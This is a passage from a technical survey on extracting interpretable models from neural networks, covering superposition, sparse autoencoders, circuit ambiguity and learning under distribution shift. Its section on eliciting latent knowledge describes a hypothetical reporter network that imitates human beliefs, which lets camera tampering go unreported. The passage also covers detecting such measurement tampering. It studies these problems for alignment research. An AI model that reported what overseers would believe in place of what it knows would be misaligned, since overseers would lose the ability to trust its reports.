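The proof of the running time has a gap. Like Boix-Adserà's proof, it relies on a limit on how many of the features the activations can represent, but here many of the features are constant. For example, in a graph of 100 points, one path for point 5 checks the edges 1–5 and 5–100. Used as the whole rule, it can only set the bit of point 5, so the bit of point 100 is no after every round and the output is always no. A probe with all weights at zero represents that output for any network. Every candidate path for any point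 except 100 therefore passes its probe. The search may have to keep all of the roughly d^r candidates for each of these points, where d is the number of inputs a rule can read. The theorem may still be true, but it needs another proof.

Le and Weber trained five-layer ResNets on random procedures with six points and six rounds. Like Boix-Adserà, they kept only the best probes at each level, in their case between 10 and 200.

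| Depth of the trees | Network's accuracy | Average probe error | Accuracy of the extracted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.21 | 74% to 76% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 90% to 91% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.10 | 63% to 68% |
| 5 | 79% | 0.06 | 66% to 69% |

The probe errors are mean squared errors on test inputs, for probes with no limit on their weights. If the features take the values 0 and 1, as in the definition, a probe that always output 1/2 would have an error of 0.25. The figures at depths 2 and 3 are therefore weak evidence for the condition, although the networks had learned these functions perfectly. With a tight limit on the weights, the errors were roughly four to nine times larger. Probing more candidates hardly helped. At depth 2, the widest search probed all 1,734 candidates and the extracted procedure was still wrong on a quarter of inputs, so the lost accuracy there came from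 the later pruning and assembly.

### Many descriptions of the same activations

Even when the explicit class has the right form, the activations may not determine a unique set of features. Suppose two units of the application-form network hold the values of x17 and x42. If we replace these values with their sum and difference, the next layer can undo the change, because half the sum plus half the difference is x17. The network still computes the same function, but neither unit corresponds to a single answer.

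The same works for any invertible matrix M. If the next layer multiplies the activations φ by a weight matrix W, then Wφ = (WM⁻¹)(Mφ), so multiplying the activations by M and the weights by M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The linear representation property still holds because it allows any weighted sum of activations, although the bound τ on the weights may have to change. A probe for a named feature such as "x17" still works, but a method that must discover the features without knowing their names cannot assume that each unit is a feature.

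Superposition makes discovery harder. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory, and its simplest case has two features in one dimension. Let a and b be never negative and usually zero, and let a single activation store a − b. The best guess is that a positive activation equals a and a negative one equals −b. This nonlinear reading is wrong only when both values are above zero, which is rare. A linear reading does much worse, leaving at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

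A layer with m activations has at most m linearly independent weighted sums, so features in superposition cannot all satisfy the exact linear representation property. They can still satisfy it approximately. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues cite, if at most k features are active at once, the width a layer needs for one linear map to read all the features approximately grows as k² times the logarithm of the number of features. A thousand times more features therefore require only a modest increase in width, provided that few are active together.

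### Recovering directions with queries

Superposition does not always prevent recovery. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x),

where x is a vector of d numbers, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and each response σᵢ is an unknown function of one number. There may be many more directions than dimensions. The algorithm can query a function that differs from f by at most ε at every point. Liu assumes that each response is zero at zero and never steeper than some slope L, and that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ.

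For a radius R and a target accuracy ε′, if ε is small enough, the algorithm returns a sum of the same form that is within ε′ of f everywhere in the ball of radius R. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ), and the required ε is an inverse polynomial in the same quantities. The algorithm also returns the direction, up to sign and an error of ε′, for every response that differs by at least ε′ from all straight lines on [−R, R]. The guarantee covers every point of the ball, so unlike a PAC guarantee, it does not depend on an input distribution.

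The method uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves, each varying along one direction. A function that depends only on v · x doesn't change at right angles to v, so its waves all vary along v and lie on a single line through the origin in the space of possible waves. The waves in a sum of n responses therefore lie on n such lines, and finding those lines gives the directions. The transform does not exist for functions that don't die away at large distances, so Liu multiplies f by a wide bell curve, which blurs each line into a thin tube.

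The algorithm then looks for regions that hold a substantial share of the total weight. It estimates each region's weight from queries, discards the region if the weight is negligible, and otherwise divides it further. Goldreich and Levin used a similar search to find the important parities in a function of yes/no inputs. Each step discards a large part of the space, so the search stays polynomial even though the number of regions is exponential in d.

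When the responses are linear, the algorithm still recovers the function, but no method can recover the individual directions. The sum of 3(v₁ · x) and 4(v₂ · x) is a single linear function, (3v₁ + 4v₂) · x, and infinitely many other pairs of directions produce the same one. Linear functions have all their Fourier weight at the origin, where the lines meet.

Liu concludes that features are identifiable in superposition as long as their responses are nonlinear, but this also depends on the limit on slopes. In two dimensions, x₁² + x₂² equals the sum of the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so squared responses do not determine the feature directions. The slope limit excludes squares, whose slopes are unbounded, but allows a response that equals t² up to |t| = R and continues as a straight line. With that response, the two pairs of directions give identical functions inside the ball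 of radius R, and only queries outside it can distinguish them.

The theorem therefore requires the network to stay close to a sum of this form on all inputs, including those far from its training data. It also covers only a single layer of responses, whereas a deep network applies further nonlinear layers to the result. Queries probably do help with learning such sums, though. Liu cites evidence that, for a broad family of algorithms, learning them from random examples takes time exponential in the smaller of n and d.

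### Dictionaries and circuits that vary between runs

Interpretability researchers usually record a network's activations on a large sample of text and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. As Shi and colleagues point out, this method uses only sampled activations, while Liu's algorithm chooses its inputs.

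Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn reproducible dictionaries. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and matched the entries of each pair's dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity. An entry counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1, and perpendicular directions score 0).

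For Pythia 160M, a small language model, with 32,768 entries per dictionary, the two runs shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the active values, gave more stable dictionaries than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of entries active.

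Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that an entry is a feature of the network in any unique sense. Shi and colleagues cite another reason for caution, which is that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way among others to divide up the activations.

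Circuits have the same problem, and in small networks researchers can count the alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two inputs, a and b. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

Méloux and colleagues enumerated every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 valid interpretations of its units as logic gates, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate formulas and searched for places in the network that carry out their steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the formula and changing the corresponding activations affected the output in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

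The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one match between formula and activations, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also looked beyond toy tasks by training a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

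This ambiguity matters little if the explicit model only has to match the network's output, because every formula for XOR is then a perfect extraction. The choice of formula matters if someone reads the intermediate steps as an account of what the network does, or if the candidates agree with the network only on the inputs used to test them.

### Faithful translation and imitation of human beliefs

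An explicit model that uses human concepts needs a mapping between those concepts and the network's activations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why data may not determine this mapping, using the example of an automated vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives camera images and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans produce a reassuring video because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has tampered with the camera. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in the second case presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its activations.

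To extract this knowledge, one could train a "reporter", a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". It would be trained on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Two different kinds of reporter fit such data. The direct translator computes the answer from the predictor's own variables. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator checks whether any position inside the room contains the diamond. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the actions.

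The two reporters give the same answers on every case that people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss on those cases, and more such cases would not help tell them apart. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. The reporters disagree when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

This resembles the earlier example of the tree, which used x42 and ignored x88 because the two answers always agreed during extraction. In that example, the owner could run the network on a form where the answers differ and see the correct output. Here, we want to know the state of the diamond as the predictor represents it, but the predictor outputs only a video, and nobody can supply the right label for the cases that would separate the two reporters.

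Christiano and colleagues considered improving the labels. A person who plans a trick knows what really happened even if an observer would not, so they could label cases that fool others. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would also get these right, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics people do not understand. They then looked for some property other than accuracy that would favour the translator, and found a counterexample to each candidate:

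| Penalty on the reporter | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition for each concept | The definitions can grow without limit as the predictor gets larger, while the simulator stays the same size |
| Computation time | The simulator has to reason from the video, while the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning | The reasoning may be easy in the training cases, and translating from a huge predictor may be slow |
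| Use of late activations | The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last | A robber may fix the camera first and decide later whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical one | A reporter can learn to make its answers look consistent |

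They thought the penalty on computation time was the most promising of the first three, since a well-chosen set of training cases might make simulation need too much computation. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to *ELK prize results*. One winning idea was to require similar answers for similar states of the world. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, slightly faster in each successive case. Once the switch happens between two frames, the simulator's answer changes abruptly, while the translator's does not. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, so that inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations but describes a very different state of the world.

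These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The counterexamples do not show that training would produce a human simulator. Whether it would depends partly on how far the network's concepts are from human ones.

### When concepts do carry over

Some theory suggests that networks can learn the variables that generate their data. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) study data that come from hidden yes/no variables. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model recovers these variables if it learns many tasks and is biased towards low-degree solutions. A function's degree is the largest number of variables in any parity needed to write the function as a weighted sum of parities.

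Such a bias can favour one set of variables over another. Suppose the hidden variables are a and b, and the tasks are to output a, to output b and to output "a and b", which have degrees 1, 1 and 2. A network could instead store a and c, where c is yes when a and b differ. This loses no information, but b is now the parity of a and c, so the degrees become 1, 2 and 2. The task of outputting a would not distinguish the two encodings on its own. This fits the finding of Méloux and colleagues that networks trained on more gates have fewer valid explanations. Zhang and colleagues add that recovery is sensitive to the network's architecture, so the result may not hold for a given trained model.

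*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees a translation from one agent's variable to another's. The two agents, here a person and a network, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the link between the observations with a hidden variable, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Whatever variable the network uses, the person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of it exactly when the person's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

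The condition is necessary because the network might use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. The person's variable would then have to be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂. The condition is sufficient because the network's variable must contain any information that the two observations share. For example, two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium each reveal its temperature, and their detailed states are independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

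In the vault, this guarantee fails where it is most needed. If perfect tampering makes the video look the same with and without the diamond, the video cannot reveal whether the diamond is there, so no pair of observations that includes the video satisfies the condition. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. A search for it using cases that people can label could still find the human simulator instead, because the simulator fits those cases too.

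*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that tampering may be easier to detect than arbitrary knowledge is to extract, because several measurements can look positive for structurally different reasons when the event is real and when it is fake. The paper calls this view quite speculative.

More recent methods try to do without reliable human labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes one that labels statements true or false so that the labels are logically consistent and the model can predict each from the others. Such methods have done well on a variety of datasets, but it is unclear whether they would do well on tasks beyond human ability. The answers people would believe are also fairly consistent, so consistency alone need not rule out the human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026)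 proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, each marked with the evaluator's quality, and then asking for an ideal evaluator's answer. The training data can include only judgments from evaluators that exist, so they do not determine what the model will answer for an ideal one.

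## What can be guaranteed when the inputs change after extraction?

An explicit model that equals the network on every possible input matches it under any distribution shift. If the two differ on even one input, they disagree every time under a deployment distribution that contains only that input. Useful guarantees for an inexact model therefore need something that PAC-distillation doesn't provide, such as a limit on how far the input distribution can shift, a sample of the new inputs, or a model that may decline to answer.

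Boix-Adserà left extending PAC-distillation to distribution shift as an open problem. Nobody appears to have published such an extension, and Le and Weber still used the original definition in 2026. However, researchers studying learning under distribution shift have worked out much of what an extended definition would need.

Let P now be the extraction distribution, rather than the Pareto measure used earlier, and let Q be the deployment distribution. The strictest definition would require the explicit model g, extracted using only a sample from P, to have error at most ε under every Q. This requires g to match the network f exactly, because if they differ on a single input, Q can put all its probability on that input. Perfect distillation guarantees an exact match only on finite input spaces. On infinite ones, the chain algorithm's rule may be wrong on any input beyond the largest in its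 sample, so a model extracted from short texts may be wrong on every long one.

### How much an error can grow

Suppose Q makes no input more than M times as likely as P does. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which g and f disagree gives

error under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M × P(x) = M × (error under P).

M is the largest ratio of an input's probability density after the shift to its density before. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) points out that much of the theory of learning under shift assumes a bound on such a ratio. If M is known, extracting to an error of ε/M on the original distribution guarantees an error of at most ε after the shift. With M = 10, the three-question trees need about 42,400 labelled forms instead of 4,240 for a final error of 1%.

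This does not work if the explicit class cannot match the network. On uniformly random forms, the best two-question tree is wrong on one of the eight combinations of x17, x42 and x88, or 12.5% of forms. If the deployment distribution contains only that combination, M = 8 and the tree's error is 100%, and more data from P would not help.

The density ratio can also greatly overstate the danger. If each of 100 answers becomes slightly more likely to be yes, the ratios multiply, and their product can be large. Another measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under P and Q. By definition, the error grows by at most this distance. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives the corresponding bound for learning from labelled examples, which adds a term for the VC dimension and another for any disagreement between the old and new labels.

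The table assumes a model that is wrong on 1% of uniformly random forms. The last column gives the largest error the change in inputs can cause.

| Change in the forms | Largest ratio M | Limit from M | Limit from total variation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now answers yes to three particular questions | 8 | 8% | 88.5% | 8% |
| Each answer is yes 55% of the time instead of 50% | about 13,800 | none | about 39% | about 9% |
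| One particular form now makes up 1% of the total | about 10^28 | none | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, the worst case arises when the network and the model disagree on the 1% of forms with the most yes answers. Most models would do much better. Whether the network and the model disagree on a form depends only on the answers that at least one of them uses, so only changes in those answers matter. If the network and the tree use only x17, x42 and x88, the relevant ratio is 1.1³, or 1.33, and the error stays below 1.4%. This bound requires the network to ignore the other 97 answers on the new forms as well as the old.

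The owner rarely knows M or the total variation distance. With 10^30 possible forms, two samples will almost never share a form, so counting cannot give the ratio. Some distances measure only the differences that matter to a given class of models, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate them. But computing them takes exponential time even for simple classes, according to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

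### Shallow trees and trees cut short

For shallow trees, relatively few random tests can establish that the explicit model matches the network exactly. Suppose the network and the explicit model both compute trees of depth r. If they disagree on one form, they also disagree on every form that gives the same answers along the two paths. The paths contain at most 2r questions, so these forms make up at least 1/4^r of all forms. For r = 3 that is 1/64, so an error below 1/64 on uniformly random forms must be zero. About 190 random forms without a disagreement establish an exact match with 95% confidence, and the match then holds for every deployment distribution. For r = 10, the same test takes about 3.1 million runs of the network.

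On uniform inputs, Boix-Adserà's algorithm stops searching a deep tree of size s at a depth of about log(s/ε). For a tree with 1,000 leaves and ε = 0.01, that depth is log₂(100,000), or 17 when rounded up. A uniformly random input reaches any given node at depth 17 with probability 1/131,072. At most 1,000 branches continue below that depth, so replacing them all with a fixed answer changes the output on at most about 0.76% of uniformly random inputs.

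Suppose the tree checks the answers to questions x1 to x17 in turn and rejects the form at the first no. Only forms with 17 yes answers reach the remaining 983 leaves, some of which accept. The cut tree replaces those leaves with a single "reject", and its error on uniform forms is below 0.001%. If the office then starts to receive only forms from experienced applicants, who answer yes to all 17 questions and whom the network accepts, the cut tree rejects every one of them.

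Searching to the full depth would avoid the cut but bring back the factor 2^r in the running time. The theorem would still allow an error of ε, and a later distribution may contain only the inputs on which the extracted model is wrong.

### When the new inputs are available

If the owner can collect a sample from Q, the network can label it, and the problem becomes ordinary distillation with D = Q. All the earlier sample sizes apply, and the sample from P is no longer needed. In the example where x42 and x88 always agreed until the following year, 30% of the new forms had x17 and x88 without x42. A random sample of ten new forms would include at least one such form with probability 97%, and running the network on that form would show that the extracted tree was wrong.

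The owner may not have the new inputs in time but may know roughly what they could be. Mixing ten plausible deployment distributions in equal parts gives an extraction distribution with M at most 10 for each of them, so an error of 0.1% on the mixture guarantees an error of at most 1% on any of the ten. This guarantee doesn't cover changes that nobody anticipated. In an image-recognition experiment in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), the smaller model's training data left out certain groups of people, and the vast majority of the test images on which the smaller and original models disagreed came from those groups.

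### Correctness has no such source of labels

If the network is wrong on the new inputs, its labels can't correct the error. Extraction can reduce the disagreement between the extracted model and the network to almost nothing, but the extracted model will then have nearly the same error as the network.

Domain adaptation is the study of whether that error can be kept small. A learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and has to predict well under Q. In the mildest version, covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label of each input stays the same. A common remedy is to reweight the training examples so that inputs more common under Q count for more. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even when the available data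 look identical for both.

Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the difficulty remains even under strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. The number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space gets larger, even when some member of a small class has zero error under Q.

In a small example, N possible forms are equally likely during training, and the correct decision is "accept" for a random half and "reject" for the rest. The following year, only forms from one of the two halves arrive, and the learner does not know which. Either "accept everything" or "reject everything" is then perfect, so the learner has only two candidate rules to choose from (M = 2). But the decisions follow no pattern, so a new form helps the learner choose only if the same form was among the labelled ones.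 With s labelled forms from training and t unlabelled forms from the following year, the expected number of forms in both samples is st/N. For 10^30 possible forms, the learner would need around 10^15 of each kind.

The weights of a network trained on the old forms would not help, since the network lacked the same information. The difficulty is that no rule in the class is good on both distributions. The better of the two constant rules is wrong on half of the training forms. Theorists therefore measure the link between the two distributions by λ, the smallest sum of a rule's errors under P and Q. Here λ is 1/2, and the guarantee for any learner without labels from Q must depend on λ to some extent.

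Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that an unknown projection of the inputs onto certain features links P and Q, and show that a learner then needs far fewer samples from Q. Someone who holds a trained network would then need to know whether it relies on those features, and labelled data from P alone may not be enough to tell.

### Letting the model decline to answer

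Kalai and Kanade use an example with four points to show why a learner may have to abstain. Each classifier in the class is a line through the origin of a plane that accepts the points on one side. During training, only two opposite points appear, u and −u. After training, two more opposite points, v and −v, make up half of the inputs. Some of the lines that label u correctly accept v, and others accept −v. Whatever a learner answers for v and −v, one of these two kinds of line would make at least one answer wrong, so the learner cannot guarantee an error below 25%. It could guarantee zero error by answering only on u and −u.

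Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a model of learning with this option in 2020. They called it PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier g and a selector, a rule that decides for each input whether to use g's answer or to reject the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these must hold:

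Pr[the selector accepts x and g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x from Q,

Pr[the selector rejects x] ≤ ε, with x from P.

Without the second condition, a selector could reject everything and never be wrong. The condition applies to P because Q may have nothing in common with P, in which case rejecting all of Q may be right. The rejection rate under Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so a mild shift causes few rejections. The error condition counts errors as a share of all inputs from Q, so if the selector accepts only 2% of them and ε is 1%, up to half of the answers it gives may be wrong.

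In TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced in 2024, the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. If it accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε under Q. If P and Q are the same, it must accept with high probability. A PQ learner can also do this by estimating how often its selector rejects inputs from Q and rejecting the whole set if that happens too often.

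The cut tree becomes safe with one small change. If it answers "don't know" wherever the algorithm removed a branch, it rejects at most 0.76% of uniformly random forms. On every other form it matches the network, whatever the deployment distribution, provided the tree is exact above the cut. This meets the PQ conditions without a sample from Q. A person, or the network itself, can then decide the rejected forms. (A system that acts cannot always stop and wait in this way.)

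If the network is still running at deployment, the ideal selector is trivial, since it can run f on each input and compare its answer with g's. In extraction, abstention matters mainly when the explicit model has to work without the network, for example because the network takes too much compute to run. The selector must then be fixed in advance.

### Deciding what to reject

Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice algorithm is one way to find the inputs to reject. It first trains a classifier c on the labelled examples. It then trains further classifiers on the inputs that c classifies as positive, to tell which came from Q and which from P, with very few mistakes on those from P. It rejects every input that any of these classifiers assigns to Q. It then does the same for the inputs that c classifies as negative.

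The slicing is necessary because a suitable separating classifier may not exist without it. For example, no line through the origin has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Among the inputs that c accepts, the true rule f is a suitable separator. It accepts nearly all of those from P, because c is nearly always right on P, and it rejects the ones that c wrongly accepts. The negation of f therefore picks out the harmful inputs and almost nothing from P.

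To train the separating classifiers, the algorithm needs a "reliable" learner, which must make almost no mistakes of one kind and as few as possible of the other. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning and reliable learning are computationally equivalent. Under widely believed hardness assumptions, PQ learning is therefore harder than PAC learning and easier than agnostic learning. All these models need a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension, so the amount of data is not the obstacle.

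Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that deciding whether to accept or reject a whole test set is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as deciding for each input, for learners that must succeed under every P. Suppose a TDS learner uses m test inputs. If it accepts, its classifier is good under Q and no input needs to be rejected. If it often rejects, it can tell m inputs from Q apart from m inputs from P. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the learner's chance of accepting falls over the m replacements, so at least one replacement causes at least 1/m of the fall. With the other m − 1 inputs held fixed at that replacement, the learner becomes a test of a single input, which accepts inputs from P slightly more often than inputs from Q.

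A test with such a small advantage is almost useless alone, so the proof combines many. It sends each input through a network of decision points with about m² log(1/ε) levels. At each point a weak test moves the input left or right, so that inputs from P gradually drift to one side and inputs from Q to the other. The procedure runs the TDS learner again on the inputs that reach each point, and stops there if the learner accepts or if one of the distributions hardly ever gets there. In the end, every region of the input space falls into one of these cases:

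- The TDS learner accepted there, and the model uses its classifier.
- Nearly all the inputs there come from Q, and the model rejects them.
- Nearly all the inputs there come from P, and any answer will do, because deployment rarely reaches the region.

The reduction from PQ learning to TDS learning runs in polynomial time, but its result isn't readable. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, there are more than four million levels. The final classifier also makes random choices and has to contain the TDS learner's code. The reduction is therefore useless for extraction, but it proves that every hardness result about PQ learning also applies to TDS learning.

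### Why halfspaces are hard without queries

A halfspace multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and accepts if the total passes a threshold. A points system for judging applications is a halfspace, and a person can follow it if the weights are few or simple. Halfspaces can be PAC learned in polynomial time. But Klivans and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces, without assumptions about P, is at least as hard as PAC learning the intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for PAC learning even the intersection of two.

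The same happens with an even simpler class, single ANDs of answers. PQ learning for ANDs would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, from random examples. The lists of sufficient conditions extracted earlier, such as "x17 and x42, or x17 and x88", are DNF formulas. If a formula has k conditions, at least one covers at least 1/k of the accepted forms and never accepts wrongly. A reliable learner for ANDs would find a rule about as good, and repeating the process would build up a classifier for the whole formula. Learning DNF formulas efficiently is a long-standing open problem, and most theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

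These results apply to learners that see only random examples, but an extractor can run the network on any input. Klivans and colleagues define a version of PQ learning in which the learner may query f freely, but only before it sees any inputs from Q. They give an algorithm for halfspaces that runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), for any P and Q. They contrast this with testable learning without a shift, where queries bring little benefit.

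### Extracting a halfspace that knows its limits

First, the algorithm replaces the threshold with the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The network then computes the sign of w · x, for an unknown vector w of length 1. Scaling x by a positive number does not change the sign, so the algorithm can also scale every input to length 1.

To estimate w, the algorithm draws random vectors from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero and runs the network on them. It keeps each vector that the network accepts, reverses each one that it rejects, and takes the average. The components at right angles to w cancel out, while the components along w add up because they are all positive. With the right scaling, the average ŵ approaches w.

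A slightly inaccurate estimate can misclassify only inputs near the boundary. Suppose ŵ lies within γ/3 of w. For an input x of length 1, the estimated score ŵ · x then differs from the true score w · x by at most γ/3. The selector accepts x if ŵ · x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value, in which case the true score has the same sign and the answer is correct. The selector also accepts every input whose true score is at least γ in absolute value.

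This is not enough if nearly all the inputs lie very close to the boundary. The algorithm therefore starts with a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates after which the training inputs, rescaled to length 1, spread about evenly over all directions. Whatever w is, at least a 1/(4d) fraction of the inputs then have a score of at least 1/(2√d) in absolute value. (If too many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace for such a transform to exist, the algorithm works inside that subspace.) The algorithm sets γ = 1/(2√d), labels these inputs, removes them, and repeats the procedure on the rest. Each round removes at least 1/(4d) of what remains, so after 4d ln(2/ε) rounds at most ε/2 of the training inputs remain unlabelled.

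At deployment, each new input passes through the stored rounds in order. The first round whose selector accepts it provides the label, and the model rejects any input that no round accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model is never wrong on an input it accepts. The algorithm uses no sample from Q, so a single extraction is valid for every later distribution. Under a severe shift, however, the model may reject most inputs.

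The constants in the proof are large. For d = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the bounds allow about 2,100 rounds with 1.4 billion queries each, or nearly three trillion runs of the network. At a million runs per second, that would take about a month. The result is also a long list of transformations rather than a single set of weights. For a points system with small whole-number points on yes/no questions, one round is enough, because every possible form lies some minimum distance from the boundary. With a small enough γ, the selector accepts all of these forms, and the single vector ŵ is an exact extraction.

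### When the network is only roughly a halfspace

A trained network will seldom be an exact halfspace, and the algorithm depends on exactness in two places.

It learns w only from random Gaussian vectors. An application form filled in with such a vector would have answers like 0.37 or −1.2, making it even less realistic than the coin-toss forms used for probing. If the network follows a halfspace on real forms and some other rule elsewhere, the average converges to the wrong direction.

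Even small deviations from a halfspace can break the guarantee. For d = 100, γ is 1/20, and ruling out errors on accepted inputs requires the estimate ŵ to stay within 2γ/3, or 1/30, of w. If the network departs from the halfspace on about 0.5% of the Gaussian vectors, and all these departures tilt the average in the same direction, this is enough to move ŵ by 1/30, however many queries the algorithm makes. This is a worst case, since departures in random directions would largely cancel, but a network's departures from a halfspace are probably systematic.

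Restricting the queries to plausible inputs could greatly increase the number needed. Klivans and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner which must never be wrong on the inputs it accepts needs exponentially many queries if these have to stay within a bounded distance of the origin. This lower bound doesn't apply to their algorithm because it can query anywhere.

The network's departures from the halfspace also cause errors on the deployment inputs. Even with a perfect estimate of w, the model is wrong wherever they occur, and those places may be more likely under Q. Klivans and colleagues bound the resulting error for learners without queries. Let η be the share of extraction inputs that the selector may reject. The selector can reject every region that Q makes more than 1/η times as likely as P does, because such regions make up at most η of P. In the remaining regions, an error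 of λ under P can grow to as much as λ/η under Q. No learner without queries can guarantee better than a constant times λ/η, even with unlimited data and computing power.

If the network disagrees with the best halfspace on 1% of inputs, the error can still be about 10% even when 10% of inputs may be rejected, and allowing fewer rejections makes the error larger. If they disagree on only 0.01% of inputs, the rejection rate and the error can both fall to about 1%. An extractor that can query the network might find the inputs where the two disagree and avoid them, but the theorem about queries covers only networks that are exactly halfspaces.

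### Lists of conditions

The hardness results above apply to extractors that must succeed under every extraction distribution. In practice, an extractor can choose the distribution, because it can generate any inputs and label them with the network. For example, it can use uniformly random forms, which make more classes learnable.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gave the first quasipolynomial-time PQ learner for DNF formulas under uniform training inputs. For a formula with s conditions over d inputs and a constant error rate, it takes d^O(log² s) time, while the best earlier method took about d^√s. The new method may not be faster for small formulas. If we ignore the constants and take logarithms to base 2, log² s is smaller than √s only when s is above 65,536, which is more conditions than anyone would read.

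The method assumes a weaker form of the density-ratio bound, which limits the ratio of averages under Q and P only for low-degree polynomials, rather than the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for every input. This works for DNF formulas because every formula f has low-degree polynomials p and q such that p(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ q(x) on all inputs and the average gap between p and q under P is small.

Suppose the classifier g has a small error under P, and consider the inputs that it wrongly accepts. On these inputs g = 1 and f = 0, so their total probability is the average of g × (1 − f), which is at most the average of g × (1 − p). Since p never exceeds f, the polynomial 1 − p is never negative. If the average of g × (1 − p) under Q is at most R times its average under P, then

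Pr[g wrongly accepts x], with x from Q, ≤ R × (Pr[g wrongly accepts x], with x from P, + average gap).

The same argument with q covers the inputs that g wrongly rejects.

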